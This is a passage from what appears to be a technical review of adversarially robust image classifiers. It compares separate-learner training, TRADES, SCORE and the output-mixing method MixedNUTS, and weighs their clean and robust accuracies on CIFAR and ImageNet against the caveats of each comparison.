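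Separate learners improve both accuracies in every row, though the gain on ImageNet is small. The comparison favours them in two ways. TRADES is reported only at β = 1, the setting most prone to unstable training, and a higher β would have made it more robust. The global network is also a running average of weights, which by itself improves adversarial training, so part of the gain may come from averaging rather than from separating the tasks. SCORE did poorly in the same experiments, with ResNet-18 reaching 32.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 44.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. These figures are hard to reconcile with SCORE's leaderboard results and may reflect unsuitable settings.

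Wang, Mo and colleagues prove that if the individual learners have low errors, the global network does too. The theorem assumes convex losses, which neural networks do not have, so the evidence for the method is experimental.

Another approach mixes the outputs of two trained networks. MixedNUTS, a method of this kind on RobustBench, combines an ordinary classifier with a robust one and reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy is 1.9 points higher than that of the 2023 WideResNet-70-16 in the table of extra training images, and its robust accuracy is 1.0 point lower. The mixture needs no further training, but every prediction requires running both networks.
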